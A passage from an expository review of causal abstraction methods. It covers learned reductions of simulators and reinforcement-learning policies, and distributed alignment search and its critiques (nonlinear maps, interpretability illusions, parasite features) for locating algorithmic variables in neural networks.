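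The high-level model is a straight line with Gaussian noise, Y = aZ + b + noise. Shifts in the low-level model become shifts of Z, and no high-level intervention may act on Y directly, so Z has to account for every change in Y. The loss is the KL divergence between the distributions of (Z, Y) produced by the two routes, averaged over the random shifts. It splits into two terms, one for how well ω predicts the distribution of Z and one for how well the straight line predicts Y from Z.

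If the low-level model is linear and Gaussian, the solution has an explicit formula. Suppose the target is a single low-level variable that influences none of the others. Let c list the direct effects of the other variables on the target, and let A contain the effects of those variables on one another, with a row for each effect and a column for each cause. Up to a common scale, the weights are:

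τ weights = c

ω weights = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ c

where I is now the identity matrix. So τ contains direct effects and ω contains total effects. In the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y with coefficients 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the cause is Z = 0.8 X₃, because every influence on Y passes through X₃. The ω weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, because a shift in any of the three variables changes Y.

This solution is unique if the experimenter shifts every variable other than the target. With a finite list of interventions, the theorem requires the unshifted case and as many linearly independent combinations of shifts as there are variables. If the experimenter never shifts X₃, then X₂ and X₃ are both perfect causes. Kekić and colleagues point out that X₃ predicts Y better, while X₂ has the advantage that the experimenter acted on it.

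### A ball, some springs and the choice of penalties

One of the paper's simulators follows a ball that rolls with friction in a landscape with two valleys. The target indicates the valley where the ball ends up, and the interventions shift its velocity at each time step. Although the ball's position near the end of the run would be the best predictor of the target, the learned cause gives most weight to position and velocity around the time the ball either crosses the hump between the valleys or fails to. This explanation is more useful because a push after that point no longer changes the outcome.

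In another test, springs connect four masses that move freely in a plane. The target is the speed of their centre of mass along a diagonal, and the user asks for two causes. The two causes the method found were the overall horizontal and vertical motion. The learned ω weights were proportional to the masses, which range from 0.17 to 1.5. This is correct because the same change in velocity adds more momentum to a heavier object.

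The method separated the two causes cleanly only with the help of two penalties. One penalizes overlap in the low-level variables the causes use, and the other penalizes giving all the weight to a single cause. Without them, both causes used horizontal velocities near the end of the run. The penalties led to the right answer here, but they favor separate causes of similar importance, which may be wrong for other systems.

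Kekić and colleagues acknowledge that the number of simulator runs, 10,000 per experiment, could be a problem for large models. The loss treats all distributions as Gaussian, so it compares only means, variances and covariances. The distribution of the ball's final position has two peaks, one for each valley, which a straight line with Gaussian noise cannot reproduce even when the loss is low.

### Explaining what a trained policy does

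*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to nonlinear maps and applies it to reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes to train a policy for choosing actions. The low-level variables are the states, actions and rewards in an episode. The interventions add a small random shift to each action before the system carries it out, and the target is the total reward.

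A general nonlinear τ would be hard to interpret, so for these tasks the cause is a sum of contributions, one for each feature at each time step. Each contribution is a weighted combination of bell-shaped curves, which one can plot as a heat map. Because the original loss ignores the shape of distributions, a flexible τ could give Z a very irregular distribution. The new loss therefore adds a penalty on the Wasserstein distance between the standardised Z and a normal distribution.

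The paper proves that an exact reduction is unique up to scale and a constant if the low-level model has additive noise, the noise meets a technical condition, and Z has some effect on the target. In ten simulated models with known answers, the method recovered the right maps with a loss near zero.

Its main tests used a pendulum and a simulated table-tennis robot. One pendulum policy received more reward when it started at the bottom right and swung clockwise than when it started at the bottom left and swung counterclockwise, although the task is symmetric. Comparing rewards from the two starting positions confirmed the bias. For a second policy, the learned ω map indicated that more negative torque late in the episode would help. Closer inspection showed that this policy often let the pendulum tip over and then swung it through a full circle to recover.

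The table-tennis policy did well when the arm swung back before the ball arrived, and badly when it swung forward too early. According to the learned map, balls near the outer edge of the table or bouncing close to the net were also difficult, which matched the positions of 400 missed balls.

These diagnoses are useful, and some come with independent checks. But the uniqueness theorem assumes shifts in all the candidate causes, and the experiments shifted only the actions. The states are like X₃ in the chain when nobody shifts it, so several explanations might fit equally well. The finding about difficult balls comes from natural variation between episodes, because the interventions never moved a ball directly.

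### When a trivial model fits perfectly

Recall that a coarse model with a single state is always consistent. A method that learns the coarse model together with the map can therefore collapse to this trivial solution, unless some other restriction rules it out. (Methods that infer hidden factors from a low-rank graph use the structure of the low-level effects for this purpose.)

Dyer and colleagues avoid the collapse by fixing τ, so the surrogate has to reproduce the counts of susceptible, infected and recovered people, which a constant model cannot do. A collapsed ω is also penalized. If ω mapped a lockdown and no lockdown to the same high-level intervention, the surrogate would predict the same epidemic for both.

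Targeted causal reduction fixes only the part of τ that defines the target, so Z could still become trivial. Suppose Z is an irrelevant variable that the shifts don't affect, and its coefficient a is zero. The high-level model then predicts the same distribution of Y under every shift. If a shift moves the mean of Y by δ, and Y is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the divergence is δ²/(2σ²). This is 0.5 when δ = σ, but only 0.005 when δ = σ/10. The target therefore prevents Z from becoming trivial when the shifts are large enough, but when they are very small, sampling noise could hide the divergence.

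The uniqueness theorem for the nonlinear version assumes that a is not zero, which excludes the trivial model. If the shifts had no effect on Y, a model with a = 0 would be correct and the choice of Z would be arbitrary. The penalty on unequal weights in the linear method addresses a different degenerate solution, in which one of several causes accounts for the whole effect and the others for none of it.

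### Merging states that have different effects

Totals chosen by hand for τ may merge states that behave differently. In the epidemic simulator, fifty infected people in one cluster have fewer susceptible neighbours than fifty scattered across the grid, yet the counts are the same. This doesn't lead to a contradiction in the surrogate, because no intervention on the list sets the infected count directly during a run. Xia and Bareinboim designed projected abstractions for cases where an intervention does set a merged value. In their example, two cheap insurance plans have claim approval rates of 0.9 and 0.1, so "choose a cheap plan" has no single effect. They interpret this intervention as a random choice between the two plans, in the proportions in which each company already sells them. One company sells the better plan in 80% of its cheap contracts and the other in 20%, which gives approval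 rates of 0.74 and 0.26. Knowing the company now helps predict which plan "cheap" refers to, so the coarse model needs an arrow from company to approval that the detailed model doesn't have. The coarse model then matches the detailed one on every high-level question, including counterfactual ones. (For the average over both companies, the paper prints 0.596, but its own model makes the companies equally common, which gives 0.5.) The answers hold only for a policy that keeps the existing mix of plans, so they wouldn't predict the effect of a campaign that promoted the worse plan.

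## Searching for alignments in neural networks

Like a simulator, a trained neural network is easier to run than to understand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network computes, often by guessing the algorithm and then looking for its variables inside the network. This is also a search for an abstraction map, with the network as the low-level model and the algorithm as the high-level one. The low-level model is completely known, because each unit's value is an explicit, noise-free function of earlier values.

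*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) defines an alignment as a set of low-level variables for each variable of the algorithm, plus a function that turns their values into a value of that variable. These are the variable map φ and the value maps α under other names, which together make up τ. People chose how to encode the inputs and interpret the outputs, so those value maps are known from the start, and the search only has to align the variables in between.

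### Swapping part of the internal state

Suppose a network adds three numbers. It might compute (a + b) + c, with a + b as an intermediate variable, or a + (b + c). Both algorithms give the same answer for every input, so ordinary runs can't distinguish them.

An interchange intervention can test a proposed alignment between a neural network and an algorithm. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records part of its internal state. They then run it on another input, the base, and replace that part of the state with the recorded values. The matching intervention runs the algorithm on the base input but sets the aligned variable to the value it takes on the source input. If the alignment is right, the network and the algorithm produce the same output.

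Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (5, 1, 1) as the source. Swapping a + b in the first algorithm gives 6 + 3 = 9. Swapping b + c in the second gives 1 + 2 = 3. Now let the network have two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.8 (a + b) − 0.6 c

h₂ = 0.6 (a + b) + 0.8 c

output = 0.2 h₁ + 1.4 h₂

The output always equals a + b + c. The hidden units (h₁, h₂) are (0.6, 4.2) for the base and (4.2, 4.4) for the source. Swapping h₁ gives an output of 6.72, swapping h₂ gives 6.28, and swapping both gives 7, the source's sum. None of these is 9 or 3, so neither algorithm seems to fit.

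But the network does compute a + b. It just spreads the result over two units, and a rotation brings it back together:

r₁ = 0.8 h₁ + 0.6 h₂ = a + b

r₂ = −0.6 h₁ + 0.8 h₂ = c

If we replace the base's r₁ of 3 with the source's 6, keep r₂ at 3 and rotate back, the hidden units become (3, 6) and the output is 9. No swap in this layer can make the network follow a + (b + c) for every pair of inputs, because the layer contains a + b but not b. The test therefore rejects a + (b + c), even though that algorithm always gives the right answer.

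### Learning the rotation

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method of Geiger and colleagues, finds such rotations by gradient descent:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions each variable of the algorithm gets.
2. Draw a base input and one or more source inputs, and compute what the algorithm would output after the swap.
3. Multiply the layer's state by an orthogonal matrix R, for the base and for the sources. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the sources, and undo the rotation.
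4. Finish the network's run, and measure the cross-entropy between its output and the algorithm's.
5. Adjust R to reduce the cross-entropy, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that determines whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. The hypothesised algorithm checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the results. In the first hidden layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. In the third layer, DAS scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. A rival algorithm that only stores the first object also scored close to 0.5 in every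 layer. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the perfect score, though, because a rotation of 16 units has only 120 free parameters.

An alignment can have a perfect score even when the network does not represent the concept itself. In another test, a BERT language model judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. DAS found a subspace for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", with an IIA of 1.00. A second rotation inside that subspace found a part that encodes a word's identity, with an IIA of 0.97 or more. The apparent representation of entailment was therefore the two words stored together. The same check on the equality network gave an IIA of 0.51, so that network seems to represent equality itself.

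### How this differs from learning maps between SCMs

| | Maps between SCMs | Alignments in networks |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level model | often known only from samples | known exactly |
| High-level model | known, sampled or learned | a hypothesis |
| Interventions | few and costly | one for every pair of inputs |
| Comparison | distributions | individual outputs |
| Known parts of τ | varies by method | inputs and outputs |
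| Result | value maps or a matrix | subspaces to swap |

In an SCM, unobserved noise determines how each individual responds. A network's input plays the same role, but researchers can observe it and give the algorithm the same input. This is a big advantage because they can compare the two models' outputs case by case, as Beckers and colleagues' definition of error requires. Samples of patients don't allow this comparison. A random map that ignores the patients can have zero error when the loss compares distributions, but it would fail a case-by-case comparison.

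IIA is closely related to abstraction error. The total variation between two deterministic outputs is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, so 1 − IIA is the average abstraction error with equal weights. But IIA covers only the output, not the algorithm's intermediate variables.

Interventions are also easy to run in large numbers. A thousand inputs give a million ordered pairs, and each swap takes only a forward pass. But a swap can set a part of the network only to values that some input produces, which is more restrictive than setting a variable to any constant.

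DAS and the covariance method for Gaussian models both use orthonormal columns. In the covariance method, this rules out ordinary sums and averages, because the loss depends on the scale of the high-level variables. Scale doesn't matter in DAS, because a swap depends only on which subspace is swapped, and every subspace has an orthonormal basis. The coordinates inside the subspace don't matter either, in line with what Zaghw and colleagues prove about re-encoding the values inside a group. Orthogonality does determine what the swap leaves unchanged, which is everything at right angles to the subspace.

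DAS also learns only part of τ, because it finds where a variable is but not which states correspond to which values. Chang and colleagues point out that such a result specifies an intervention rather than a map between values, and that high IIA on the tested pairs doesn't establish an exact abstraction.

### Larger models and faster searches

With plain DAS, researchers have to try different subspace sizes. Boundless DAS, introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the sizes along with the rotation. Each variable gets a mask of numbers between 0 and 1, and gradient descent moves the boundaries between the masks. For m variables and n dimensions, this reduces the search complexity from order n × m to order m. *Interpretability at Scale* uses the method to study how Alpaca, an instruction-following language model, solves a numerical reasoning problem.

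A language model has a separate internal state for each token of the text, so the search must also find the right token. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to choose the tokens and construct the features. Applied to Llama3-8B, it had the best results so far on RAVEL, a benchmark for separating concepts in a model's hidden states.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on common tasks. DAS was the best method for locating an algorithm's variables. Features from sparse autoencoders, which learn to describe a network's states without being given the variables to look for, were no better than single neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods brought substantial improvements in a later competition on the same benchmark.

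The transport method of Chang and colleagues, which matches variables to parts of a network, can also narrow down where DAS needs to search. On a small network that adds four-bit numbers, they used transport to find where each carry is stored and then ran DAS only there. This gave an IIA of 0.991, the same as running DAS everywhere, in 15 seconds instead of 55.

Another experiment tested Gemma-2-2B, a language model, on multiple-choice questions. The hypothesised algorithm finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter.

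| Method | IIA, position | IIA, letter | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS in every layer | 0.922 | 0.870 | 510 |
| DAS in layers chosen by transport | 0.881 | 0.869 | 25 |
| Transport alone | 0.764 | 0.958 | 68 |
| Learned mask | 0.770 | 0.944 | 15 |

Choosing the layers by transport makes DAS about 20 times as fast, with a small loss of accuracy. The case for using transport alone is weaker, because a simpler method (last row), which learns which principal components of the state to swap, did about as well in less than a quarter of the time.

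### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

More than one algorithm can align with the same network. Suppose the adding network has three hidden units that store a, b and c separately, and an output that adds them in one step. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same effect on the output as swapping a + b in the algorithm (a + b) + c, and swapping along (0, 1, 1)/√2 has the same effect as swapping b + c in a + (b + c). DAS would find both algorithms with an IIA of 1, even though the network computes neither a + b nor b + c as an intermediate step.

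The problem becomes much worse with nonlinear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow any invertible function in place of the rotation. They prove that any network then aligns perfectly with any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

- there are countably many possible inputs;
- every layer keeps all the information about the input;
- every output is reachable from some state of each layer;
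- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

Since a layer's state determines the input, a flexible enough map can compute any variable of the algorithm from that state. After the swap, the inverse map can send the result to a state that produces whatever output the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

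Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent finds such maps in practice, using invertible neural networks as the maps. On the equality task, the intermediate variables had appeared easy to find in the first layer and hard to find in the third when the maps were linear. That difference disappeared with nonlinear maps. IIA exceeded 0.8 even on a network with random weights.

They also used a task in which a language model completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the bread to". The right answer is Anna, the name that appears only once. The models came from the Pythia series and had 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the larger ones learn the task, but nonlinear maps aligned models of every size with an algorithm that solves the task, and the alignment was perfect for models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover untrained models, because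 it assumes that the network solves the task.

Part of the answer is to test on inputs that differ more from the training inputs. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, not that a map learned from limited data will work on other inputs. The perfect scores came from held-out sentences that shared names with the training set. When the test sentences used different names, the learned maps had low IIA. As with held-out interventions between SCMs, new samples of the same kind are too easy a test.

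The other reply is to restrict the maps. During the training of the largest Pythia model, linear maps improved roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while the most flexible nonlinear map fitted almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps to researchers who have reason to believe that a network stores the features linearly, but this is an assumption about the network, and there is growing evidence that some features are nonlinear. The better scores of nonlinear methods in the competition may therefore mean that these methods find variables that rotations miss, or that the maps themselves perform more of the computation.

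Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network is a useful control. When Geiger and colleagues did this for DAS, the rotation couldn't raise IIA above chance on small random networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. So even a rotation can exploit random structure if there is enough of it. Sun and colleagues discuss a similar risk for HyperDAS, that a powerful method may add information to a network instead of interpreting it.

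### Directions that are normally inactive

Linear maps have problems of their own, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed with a tiny network that copies its input x:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 2 h₂ + h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for every input, so only the third passes the input on to the output. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, with x = 5 as the source and x = 1 as the base, changes the hidden units to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5, which is what x = 5 would give. But the third unit is still 1. The output changed because the swap used the difference in the first unit to make the second nonzero.

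Makelov and colleagues argue that this also happens in GPT-2 Small on the sentence-completion task. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. They searched the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and, separately, the neurons of one feed-forward block that earlier work had found unimportant for this task. The table shows how far each swap reduced the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one (at 100% the two are equally likely) and how often it flipped the model's answer. The disconnected part of a direction is the part that the network's next weights ignore.

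| What the swap replaces | Fall in log-odds | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the block's entire state slightly strengthens the right answer, but replacing a single direction in it weakens that answer considerably. Most of this weakening disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed. The direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect after the same removal, so Makelov and colleagues regard it as genuine.

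In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that flipping only 4.2% of answers means that DAS found nothing. They also point out that log-odds can halve without visibly changing behaviour, for instance when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. The change here was larger. The model's log-odds average about 3.5, or 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, and a fall of 46.7% reduces this to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that three such components together could flip the answer.

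The criterion is also questionable. In the tiny network, the third unit is obviously the right answer, but its direction has a disconnected part too, because changes in h₂ and h₃ that cancel don't affect the output. Without that part, the swap from 1 to 5 gives an output of only 1.8, so the criterion would reject the unit that carries the signal. Wu and colleagues conclude that such directions are an ordinary feature of a network's geometry. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the tiny network, where a rotation can exchange the roles of the directions, but not in GPT-2.

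In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue convincingly that such a direction aligns the network with the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer". Like any other learned model, DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples. Wu and colleagues cite their own study of Alpaca, where IIA was around 85% even on quite different inputs.

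The two sides agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests, since neither thinks the feed-forward block stores the order of the names. They leave open whether a direction with high IIA can be equally misleading.

### Linking unrelated directions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that it can, at least when the map is slightly more flexible than a rotation. Let Δ be the difference between the source's state and the base's. A swap along a single unit direction v of a rotation changes the base's state by

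(v · Δ) v

while a general invertible linear map can change it by

(p · Δ) q, where p · q = 1

With a rotation, the direction that determines the size of the change is also the direction in which the state moves, but with a general linear map the two can differ.

Suppose a direction d separates inputs by some feature, and an orthogonal direction s controls the output, but the inputs don't differ along s. A rotation can move the state along s by at most half the difference along d, which it does by mixing the two directions equally. A linear map with p = d and q = d + Ks moves the state along s by K times that difference, and K can be arbitrarily large. The paper proves that if the inputs cluster tightly enough along d, some linear map always passes the interchange test, whether or not the network connects the two directions. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

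One of the paper's tests used a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The map was a rotation followed by a free linear map on just two coordinates. Pythia-1B handles ordinary agreement well, but swaps with this map made the subject's gender control the verb.

Unlike the first rule, the rule in the second test is a plausible explanation of how a language model works. To add 38 and 45, a natural algorithm adds the units, carries a one, and adds it to the tens. If the carry is replaced with its value from a sum that doesn't need one, the answer should drop from 83 to 73. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, but rotations had failed to find a carry variable in it. The slightly more flexible map found a subspace where swapping values had the predicted effect.

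Sutter and colleagues then removed that two-dimensional subspace from the model's state, and accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with 99.1% when they removed random subspaces of the same size. They acknowledge that networks can compensate for missing parts, so a small fall isn't conclusive. They could also link the same carry information to changes other than ten, which is more telling because no ordinary method of addition would predict it. Llama may still store a carry variable nonlinearly.

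One can also check whether the edited state resembles any state the network produces by itself. In the tiny copying network it does not, because the edit sets the second unit to 2 when it should always be 0. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) separates harmless departures from the network's usual states from harmful ones. The check is less reliable for linked directions, since s may be active for other inputs, and the edited state can then look normal.

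Plotting the outputs worked better. Sutter and colleagues moved the model's state to points throughout the two-dimensional subspace and recorded the output at each one. For real agreement between subject and verb, singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form. For gender and for the carry, the inputs differed along one diagonal while the output changed along the other. This kind of plot requires a very small subspace, whereas the subspaces DAS found in one of the Gemma runs had 32 and 512 dimensions.
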